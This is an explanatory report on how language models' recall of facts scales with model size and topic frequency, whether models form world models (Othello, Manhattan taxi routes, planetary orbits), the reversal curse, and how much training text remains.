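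Smith and colleagues combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. This produced 8,913 references. An automated service checked each one's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against scholarly databases, and another language model judged whether it was relevant to the topic. The product of the two scores is the quality, which runs from 0 for fabricated or irrelevant references to 1 for perfect ones. The formula is:

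quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of published works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The fitted constants are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19.

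The researchers explain the formula in terms of signal and noise. A model has to store more facts than it has separate places for, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. A fact that appears more often in training leaves a stronger signal, and a larger model has less background noise, so recall depends on the ratio of signal to noise. The researchers add that this explanation motivated the formula but does not prove it.

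They fitted the formula to only part of their data, 3,661 references from 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. All 16 are dense models, meaning they use every parameter for every token. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18 percentage points. Much of the rest comes from differences in training, since two models of the same size could differ by as much as 0.23 in quality.

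### What ten times more parameters buys

Multiplying *P* by ten adds 1.48 to the number inside σ. The gain in quality depends on the starting point. A model with a quality of 0.50 rises to 0.81, one at 0.10 rises to 0.33, and one at 0.90 rises only to 0.98. The table shows these gains for the most and least common topics in the study.

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
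|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 700 billion | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 7 trillion | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The last two rows lie outside the range of the fit. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was not among the 16 models, provides a check on them. The formula predicts scores of 0.91 on climate change and 0.56 on rural dropout prevention. Its real scores were 0.90 and 0.43, so the prediction was close for the common topic and too high for the rare one.

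As models grow, gains on the common topic shrink quickly, while performance on the rare topic keeps improving but requires much larger models. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need roughly 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural dropout prevention. The rounded constants above give 33 trillion. Both figures are at least twenty times the size of V4-Pro, and the shortfall on the rare topic suggests the true requirement is higher.

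According to the formula, a topic would need about 1,650 times more published works (10 raised to the power 1.48 / 0.46) to improve a model's recall as much as ten times more parameters would. But *S* counts the works that exist on a topic, not how often a model saw each fact, and new papers mostly add new facts rather than repeat old ones. The ratio therefore doesn't rule out improving recall through better text.

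As models grow, they recall less-cited papers. Among the papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The smallest models fill in a template instead of recalling separate works. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

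The study tested one kind of fact, in English, with one prompt. Smith also co-founded the service that checked the references, although the other four researchers handled its validation. Human reviewers found no fakes among the references it had certified. The constants may well differ for sports results or chemical properties. The general shape is less doubtful, because Bojie Li found a similar dependence on size using quite different questions.

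### Recall at a fixed size

Bojie Li released his Incompressible Knowledge Probes in April 2026 and revised it in July. The test has 1,400 questions, divided equally into seven tiers of obscurity. The first tier includes the capital of Norway, the fifth includes the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh includes the country where Tadekho Hill lies. To sort the questions, Li tried them on six increasingly capable models, from one with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. He put each question in the tier of the weakest model that could answer it, or in the seventh if all six failed.

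He calls the facts incompressible because nobody can derive them. A model that understands arithmetic can work out sums instead of storing every answer, but it has to store the founding year of a particular museum. If the museum could have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the year takes about nine bits, whatever the model's design.

For the July revision, Li removed ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311, and used 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to a model's score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. The fitted line, reconstructed from his published estimates, puts a 7-billion-parameter model at about 38%, a 70-billion one at 54% and a 700-billion one at 69%.

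The long tail of rare facts reconciles this result with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which models with ten times as many parameters stored ten times as many facts. Suppose there are a million common facts, 10 million less common ones and 100 million rare ones, and a test has 100 questions on each group. A model that has stored the most common 11 million facts answers 200 questions. To answer the other 100, it must store all 111 million facts, so its score rises by only half while its knowledge grows about tenfold.

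Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same pattern in small models. A model with 32 groups stored only about 1.3 times less knowledge than a dense model of the same total size, though it used 8.8% of its parameters per token. A developer can therefore increase how many facts a model can store without increasing the computation per token proportionally.

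In the result that matters most for forecasting, Bojie Li estimated from 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 that the score rose by 0.13 percentage points per month among models of equal size. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with no improvement.

The results are also compatible with a small yearly gain. The top of that interval is about 4 points a year, as much as a model would gain from becoming 1.8 times larger. Even so, nearly three years of better data, training methods and designs did little or nothing to increase how many obscure facts a model of a given size could recall. For facts of this kind, the fixed-size claim looks false, or nearly so.

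The line may be flat only because newer models decline more questions, which lowers their scores even if they know just as much. Among Anthropic's Sonnet models, whose sizes are unknown, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the fifth-tier questions and Sonnet 4 declined 85%. But the line was also flat in the first version of the test, which deducted a point for each wrong answer and so made declining better than guessing wrong. More caution should lower scores without that deduction and often raise them with it, so it probably isn't hiding a large improvement.

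The other feature is how Li selected questions. He dropped those that a smaller model in his series answered correctly and a larger one missed, which favors facts whose recall depends on model size. SimpleQA's questions weren't filtered this way, and Li found no measurable gain over time there either, though he had SimpleQA scores for only ten models.

### The densing law

Many other skills do fit into ever smaller models. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed the "densing law", which holds that capability per parameter doubles roughly every three and a half months. At that rate, a model could match one ten times its size from a year earlier. If the law held for obscure facts, scores on Bojie Li's test would have risen by about 15 points a year at a fixed model size, nearly four times the upper bound of his interval.

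Li ran the same analysis on published scores from better-known tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that take a good deal of reasoning.

| Test | Open-weight models | Change per year at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | +0.4 points |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 100 | +1.6 points |
| MMLU | 30 | +7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +10 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | +24 points |

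Small models have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. A procedure can be compressed, since one method for solving equations covers every equation of that type, and better training can produce a more compact version of the method. Some of the gain on the lower three tests could have other causes, since developers reported the scores themselves and the questions have long been public.

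The law's exact rate deserves less trust than its direction. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. That is a tenfold reduction in size over three years, but the law predicts it would take one. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, consider Li's paper suspect. Among other things, they ask whether its trend only reflects developers using more computing power to train small models. They also object to Li's claim to have "falsified" the law, because its proponents never meant it to cover the recall of facts.

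### What survived the replication

Benjamin and Lawrence had set out to check Li's estimates of the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. Li had reasoned that if a model's size predicts its score, its score can also predict its size. His estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spread quickly on Twitter. Benjamin and Lawrence reran his code and found two significant faults.

The first problem was in the scoring. Each wrong answer deducted a point, so a small model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the harder tiers. The paper stated that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This lifted the smallest models' scores from around −0.39 to around 0.05 and flattened the line relating score to size, which inflated the size estimates for the highest scorers.

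The second fault was in the questions, 131 of which they flagged as ambiguous or wrong. One was about which country Cape Simpson is in. The answer key listed Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also each have a Cape Simpson.

Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence warn against believing that number either, and treat the drop as evidence that the method can't yet measure the size of commercial models. In his reply, Bojie Li agreed that "no single point estimate is honest" and listed alternative ways of scoring and fitting that put GPT-5.5 between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion. He also said that he and his AI agents had produced the paper, code and website in about four days.

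Benjamin and Lawrence checked the finding on time by refitting the model with adjustments for developer and model family, without the reasoning versions, without the open-weight models that had defined the tiers, and under both scoring rules. In every refit, the monthly change at a fixed size stayed within 0.4 points of zero, whereas the densing law implies a change of 1.17 points.

Their check applies to the April version, which used 89 models for the size estimates and 96 for the time trend. Nobody seems to have replicated the July revision, in which Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers, removed 89 doubtful questions and added newer models. He now estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The time trend changed from −0.10 to +0.13 points per month, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

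The time trend holds up but the size estimates do not, even though both come from the same scores. The size estimates extend a line beyond nearly all the models used to fit it, and they magnify small errors. On the July line, a five-point change in a model's score doubles its estimated size. The time trend compares only open-weight models of known size, so an error that affects old and new models alike mostly cancels out.

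### Flat recall and rising records

The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 67% in ten months, while recall at a fixed model size did not change. More guessing does not account for the rise, so something else must explain how both findings can be true.

Size is the simplest possible explanation, but it would require very fast growth. The flat line describes models of equal size, so the best models could still know more because they are bigger. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, however, a gain of 28 points would require a model 58 times larger, which is hard to believe in ten months. Even at 29.7 points, the rate for the steepest tier in Bojie Li's test, the model would have to be nine times larger, which would still be a great deal of growth in that time.

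Much less growth might be enough if the questions are at the edge of what the best models know. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the overall score on Li's test rose from 75.8% to 82.6%, which on his line corresponds to a model 2.7 times larger. On the sixth tier, where the leading models differ most, the score jumped from 43.9% to 67.4%. On AA-Omniscience, another hard test, the same two models went from 39% to 57%. Li interprets the jump as a real increase in size. But he infers the size from the score, so the argument is partly circular, and OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count.

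Longer thinking can also help a model recall facts that it has stored but doesn't produce immediately. In 30 comparisons of the same model with and without thinking, thinking added 2.3 points on average. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose sixth-tier score rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. Thinking may therefore account for some records, but it can't account for much of the rise since GPT-5, because GPT-5 was already using its high reasoning setting when it scored 39%.

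A third possibility is that developers have changed which facts their models store, which they can do even if capacity limits the total. AA-Omniscience covers law, health, business and software, where customers pay for correct answers, so developers have good reason to include more and cleaner text on those subjects. Few customers need the facts Li tests, such as the founding year of a town in Maine or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. A model of constant size could therefore improve on AA-Omniscience without improving on Li's questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with junk text and markers show that such choices can have a large effect, at least in small models.

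Running AA-Omniscience on open-weight models of roughly equal size from successive years could separate this from growth in size. If their accuracy is flat too, the records come mainly from larger models, and the next record will depend on whether developers are willing to build and run an even larger one. If their accuracy rises, better-chosen text explains part of the improvement, and a forecast has to consider how much more of that text there is.

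## Knowing facts and knowing how things work

A chatbot could store far more facts without understanding any better how things work. Researchers who study this understanding look for a world model, an internal representation that supports correct answers about situations the model did not meet in training. A store of facts helps only with the questions it covers. Similarly, a driver who has memorized a thousand routes can get from the station to the museum without a map, but needs one to find a way around a closed street.

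### Two views of prediction

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so people disagree about whether it can produce a world model at all.

Better prediction should eventually require a better model of the world, the argument goes, because possible situations far outnumber the training examples. A model of the process that produced the text covers every case, including those missing from a list of memorized patterns, and takes up less room than the list. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this for systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as board games and street networks. If a model allows every legal next step at every point, and no illegal one, it can generate exactly the sequences that the real system allows.

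But the proof requires perfect prediction, and near-perfect prediction can be very weak evidence that a model knows how things work. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. Any column with space left is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the game, gives a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up until near the end. Skeptics suspect that language models also rely on shortcuts, which work on ordinary text but fail on new cases.

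### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known evidence for world models comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, without showing the board or stating the rules.

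On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this. The researchers also trained a version without games that start with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then tested whether the model represented the board internally. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, while a probe of an untrained model was wrong about 26%. Next, they altered the internal activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite color. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which is evidence that the model used this representation to predict moves.

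Later studies strengthened the result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model stores each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, which is a simpler form than black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

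The training games matter a great deal, though. Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT allows the same continuations after two different openings that reach the same position. The version trained on random games did well, but a version trained on championship games failed on most pairs, and it soon predicted illegal moves when the researchers forced unusual ones on it. Random games are more varied than expert games, but there were also far more of them (20 million, against about 110,000), so we can't tell from this comparison whether variety or quantity made the difference.

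Even a good board representation may not carry over fully to new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello models further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones, so the models had sometimes recovered only enough of the board to predict the next move. What they had learned was still useful for judging which color had more discs. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

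### A taxi that finds its way without a map

The best-known evidence against world models is a 2024 study in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides through Manhattan's network of 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N, NW, E". One model learned from shortest routes and another from "noisy" shortest routes, for which the researchers varied the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks.

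All three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When that probability was 1%, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%.

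The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few errors could produce such a map, they added random errors to routes from the real network at the model's error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

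Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the internal activity of the same kinds of model and partly overturned that conclusion. The table combines its results with the 2024 detour tests. The last column gives the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from that activity at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Valid, no detours | Valid, 10% detours | Intersections identified |
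|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 99% | 6% | 13% |
| Noisy shortest | 31 million | 96% | 4% | 17% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

The random-walk model had a map and used it to choose its turns. When the researchers changed its internal position to a different intersection, its next turn was correct for the new intersection in 93% of cases. When they substituted a random intersection instead, the model made that turn only 8% of the time.

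The model's errors came from confusing the taxi's current intersection with another. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal space, so their representations overlap. On long trips, the representation of the current intersection weakens and another can become stronger. The model may then propose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not where the taxi is. The trips used to draw the map were typically 32 moves from start to goal, compared with 9 in training, and 8.5% of the map trips contained an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the representation of the correct intersection, that share fell to 2.7%.

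The skeptical conclusion holds up better for the two models trained on shortest routes. They represent location to some extent, since the 2024 probe identified the shortest-route model's current intersection in 91% of its test examples. But even rare detours ruin their routes, and their maps are weak, with one of the worst belonging to the model that was best at finding short routes.

The amount of training data alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The noisy model was as large as the random-walk model and saw more than ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model, but its map was hardly better than the shortest-route model's. Random walks visit places and make turns that no efficient route includes, so a model trained on them can't rely on a few heavily used roads. By analogy, a chatbot might model a subject better if its training text covers it from many angles than if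 the text keeps repeating the same explanation, although nobody has shown an equivalent of the taxi result in ordinary language.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Planets provide a harder test, because one can predict an orbit without knowing why the planet follows it. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and *r* is the distance between them. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means an exact match).

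They then trained the model further on examples of the force itself and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One used a single mass and ignored distance. When they gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

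Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbors. In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors during training to make the model more robust. They also varied how many past positions it could use.

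With only two past positions, the model represented the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999), so it was in effect Newtonian. With 100, it was in effect Keplerian, because it represented the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (0.998).

The Kepler version predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. This is a direct problem for the argument that better prediction forces a better model of the world. The model had still learned something general, since an ellipse is real structure rather than a list of memorized positions. But the force law is more widely useful, because it also applies to a spacecraft that fires its engines, where the ellipse doesn't help. Training favored the ellipse because it best predicted the training data.

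### The evidence from chatbots

All these models learned from game moves, turns or coordinates. Chatbots learn from text that states Newton's law explicitly, and Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of whether chatbots could use it. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at 10 of those times. The prompt called the forces "outcomes", without explaining what they were, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor.

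A chatbot can therefore state a law and still fail to recognize a case where it applies. But the test covered only five solar systems and three models from 2025, and it required each model to write out hundreds of numbers. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the result is weak evidence about the leading chatbots of late 2026.

An earlier test, in the 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, used seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement. The researchers also gave chatbots pairs of different clue lists that allowed the same arrangements, and asked which further clues were possible. More than half the time, the chatbots gave different answers for the two lists, although the correct answers were the same. These models predate the spread of reasoning models, which can write out all six possible arrangements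 and rule out those that don't fit the clues. A newer model might therefore pass this way even if its internal representation of the puzzle is no better.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Some failures concern single facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When questions gave the description and asked for the name, the same order as in training, the model was right 96.7% of the time. For other facts, the training sentences had put the name first. Accuracy on the same kind of question was then 0%, and the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

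This happens because training on a sentence that gives a name and then a description adjusts the model's parameters so that the description becomes more probable after the name. It does nothing to make the name more probable after the description. A person who learns that two expressions refer to the same individual can usually recall either one from the other.

The pattern is similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of well-known celebrities 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues gave it ten attempts per question. It knew that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, probably because few documents start with the mother. GPT-4 easily reverses the fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem is recall rather than logic.

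The problem has persisted since GPT-4, at least in small models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-3 on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. With ordinary next-token training, the model still scored near 0% when asked to reverse the one-direction facts. Showing it each fact first with a part hidden and then in full raised accuracy to 45% for invented celebrities and 17% for nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to 0% when the researchers never hid the part that the reversed question asks for.

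Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse, and found no special connection between them. The model seems to have stored the two separately. Their method could have missed a more complicated link, but the result suggests that a model can get better at reversed questions by storing more, without storing the two directions as one fact.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reversed questions by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. They argue that ordinary training doesn't fix the problem even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and, unlike famous ones, may appear in only one order.

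None of this shows how often the leading chatbots of 2026 fail this way. They may have been trained on more facts stated in both directions. A reasoning model can also look for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing famous actors, recalling each one's mother, and stopping when the names match. Once it has written "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it can easily reverse the fact because the fact is now in its own text. This method works for film stars but would take far too long for an obscure engineer, because the model wouldn't know which candidates to list.

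### Questions that take two steps

Answering "In which year was the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' born?" requires two facts, the composer's name and year of birth. A model can have learned both and still get the answer wrong. To answer immediately, it has to find the name and then use it to find the year in a single pass through its layers, so the name has to be available before the layers that supply the year. If the model writes the name first, finding the year takes only one more step.

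Suppose a model recalls each of the two facts needed for a two-step question 80% of the time, independently of the other, and always combines them correctly. It should answer 64% of such questions correctly. A lower score would suggest that the model has trouble combining facts. If a later model recalled each fact 90% of the time, the expected score would rise to 81%, with no improvement in combining them.

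Scores on two-step questions can also improve even when the model's parameters contain nothing new, because a reasoning model writes down the intermediate answer. To measure how well a model combines facts, a forecaster should test each fact separately, compare the two-step score with the product of the single-fact scores, and specify whether the model may write intermediate steps.

### More parameters or more text

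Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* that recall and reasoning do not depend on the same resources, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters. A forecast of one may therefore not hold for the other.

Pretraining takes roughly 6*pt* operations, where *p* is the number of parameters and *t* is the number of training tokens. If the number of operations is fixed, a developer can increase one only by reducing the other. For example, 3 × 10²¹ operations are enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, or one with 2 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens.

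Roberts and colleagues trained models with different balances of parameters and training text at nine compute budgets, then tested them on 19 datasets of knowledge questions and programming tasks. They used programming as a stand-in for reasoning, which is hard to define. At the same budget, the best model for knowledge questions had more parameters and less training text than the best model for programming.

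The cause could have been the training text, which was about 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. To test this, the researchers varied these shares widely at the smallest budget. A larger share of relevant text shifted the best balance toward more parameters for both skills, but at equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, which fits the storage limits found in other experiments.

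The best balance of model size and training text for knowledge questions differed most from the usual one at small training budgets, so the difference may matter less for the biggest chatbots. Programming is also only one kind of reasoning, and it requires some memorized facts, such as the names of functions. Still, the result means that a commercial decision can affect the two skills differently. A developer who wants a model that is cheap to run will keep it small and train it on more text, which favors programming over recall.

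### Whether recall can stand in for understanding

A forecast of recall can't be used as a forecast of understanding. The two often improve together because developers tend to increase parameters, text and computing power at the same time, but they aren't linked closely enough for one to reliably predict the other. Bojie Li found that among models of equal size, scores on reasoning-heavy tests rose quickly while recall of obscure facts barely changed. Someone who had used recall to predict reasoning would have missed nearly all of that progress.

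A developer can also add facts, including old facts stated in reverse, without giving the model a better way to handle new situations. Accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has learned how something works either, since the best route finder had a poor map and the best predictor of orbits used ellipses instead of forces. Both sides of the argument about prediction are partly right, because training does produce world models when the data are varied enough that shortcuts fail, but it can stop at a shortcut that predicts the data well.

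A forecast about understanding therefore needs its own test, with cases that differ from the training text in a specified way. The forecaster could adapt the planetary test by inventing a force that weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square, giving the chatbot ten values, and asking for the others. Reciting Newton's law would produce wrong answers. A usable forecast might be a 70% probability (again only an illustration) that by the end of 2027 some chatbot will predict the remaining forces to within 5% in at least 90 of 100 such systems, without outside tools or a hint that the numbers are forces. Success would show that the chatbot can discover a simple law from a few examples, but not that it understands contracts or can tell where the coin is after someone lifts the cup.

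## Where new knowledge can come from

If better-chosen text explains part of the recent rise in recall, a forecaster needs to know how much text developers still have to choose from. Developers can also train on newer text, connect the chatbot to a search engine, or build a larger model that retains more of its training text.

### How much text is left

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). It starts with the indexed web, the part that search engines list. It estimates that Google's index has about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published median, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

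Much of this text is advertising, spam or otherwise useless. Judging by other researchers' filtering experiments, only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. But developers can use good text more than once, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much of it. If a quarter of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition is equivalent to tripling that amount, the effective stock is about 380 trillion tokens. Their estimate is around 300 trillion.

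Villalobos and colleagues then compared this stock with demand. The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this projection with another based on the growth of computing power. Their median estimate was that a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a small one on extra text, which would make the date earlier.

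The date has already moved once. The 2022 version predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) explain that they had assumed about half of all high-quality text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, which made the estimated stock five times larger. The discovery that models can reuse text without much harm multiplied the estimate by another two to five. The amount of text had hardly changed, so another discovery about which text is useful could move the date again.

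The revised forecast roughly fits what has happened since. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to run out when a training run used about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI, the research institute where several of them worked, lists xAI's Grok 4, from summer 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. It estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a hundredfold increase would take just under three years, until mid-2028. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

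Web pages repeat each other, so a trillion more tokens doesn't bring a fixed number of new facts. *Beyond Questions* (2026) used a language model to extract facts about 100 randomly chosen subjects from up to 200 web documents each. On average, the first 20 documents contained 41% of the information in all 200, so ten times as many documents yielded only about 2.4 times as many facts. A fact that first turns up in the 150th document is also likely to be rare, and a model seldom stores a fact that appears only once or twice in its training data.

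### Text that crawlers can't reach

Some publishers don't want AI developers to use their work. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl stopped collecting *New York Times* articles and removed them from recent versions of its archive because of copyright concerns.

When a site blocks crawlers, how much knowledge a model loses depends on whether other sites repeat the information. Cheng and colleagues examined a training set called RefinedWeb, whose developers had left out wikipedia.org, and still found Wikipedia text that other websites had copied. A model can learn the result of a national election from thousands of pages even if one newspaper blocks crawlers. But if only that newspaper reported a local court case, the details will be missing from the training text. Restrictions on crawling therefore probably make models lose more rare facts than common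 ones, although this is an inference from how models store facts, not a measurement.

A developer can get some of this text back by paying for it. A license for a regional newspaper's archive, for instance, might add few tokens but many facts that appear nowhere else. The archive has to be digitized first. If the building records for Kiruna's old town hall exist only on paper, crawling more of the web won't reveal the architect. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls history that today's web rarely discusses the "Forgotten Past", and notes that models do worst on regions whose records were digitized late or unevenly.

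Private text is a much larger source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each contain around a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens. Adding both would delay the point when developers run out of text by only about a year and a half, because demand more than doubles every year. The researchers doubt that developers could use most of this text, since it belongs to competing companies and training on it would seriously violate users' privacy. Private messages are also a poor source of world knowledge, because much of their content is about people nobody else will ask about.

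Some knowledge has never been written down, such as the sound a particular pump makes before it fails. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying a few hundred pump mechanics to describe their work would be far more realistic. The researchers also suggest that models could eventually learn from sensors and their own experiments, which they expect will become necessary for models to surpass what people know about the world.

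### What synthetic text can add

Language models can write enormous amounts of training text, but that text doesn't necessarily add information. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

Synthetic text can make a rare fact common in a model's training data. Suppose the founding year of a small town appears in one sentence of one local history. Given that page, a model can generate fifty versions of the fact, with the year before or after the town's name, and can infer that the town is older than its neighbor. A new model trained on all fifty versions is much more likely to store the fact than one trained once on the original sentence, though the fact still takes up some of the model's limited capacity.

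If the page is missing, the model that writes the synthetic text can leave out the year or guess it, but it can't recover a year that none of its sources contained. Guessing is worse, because fifty passages repeating a wrong year would effectively teach the next model a false fact.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a proof or run a program and discard the failures, so a model can generate useful training material that no person wrote. AlphaGeometry, a system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data. The founding year of a town can be checked only by finding a source. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic text reliable only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Developers have probably widened that range since, but they still need a source for each new fact.

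Synthetic text also tends to lack variety. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that if you ask a model to reflect on the same book chapter ten times, each answer looks reasonable but all ten are nearly the same. A model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse. For factual knowledge, the danger is that the synthetic versions all repeat the chapter's most obvious points and leave out the details worth adding. Mixing in human-written text reduces the problem.

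### Why a later cutoff is not enough

New training text also has to keep up with a changing world. *Beyond Questions* classified another random sample of 100 subjects by how likely the knowledge about them was to change. It will never change for 46% of them, such as chemical compounds and people who have died. It probably won't change for 29%, and probably will for 25%, such as young public figures. An old model therefore keeps much of its value, but people are likely to ask about living celebrities and politicians more often than a random sample would suggest. The sample also can't include people and companies that became known only later.

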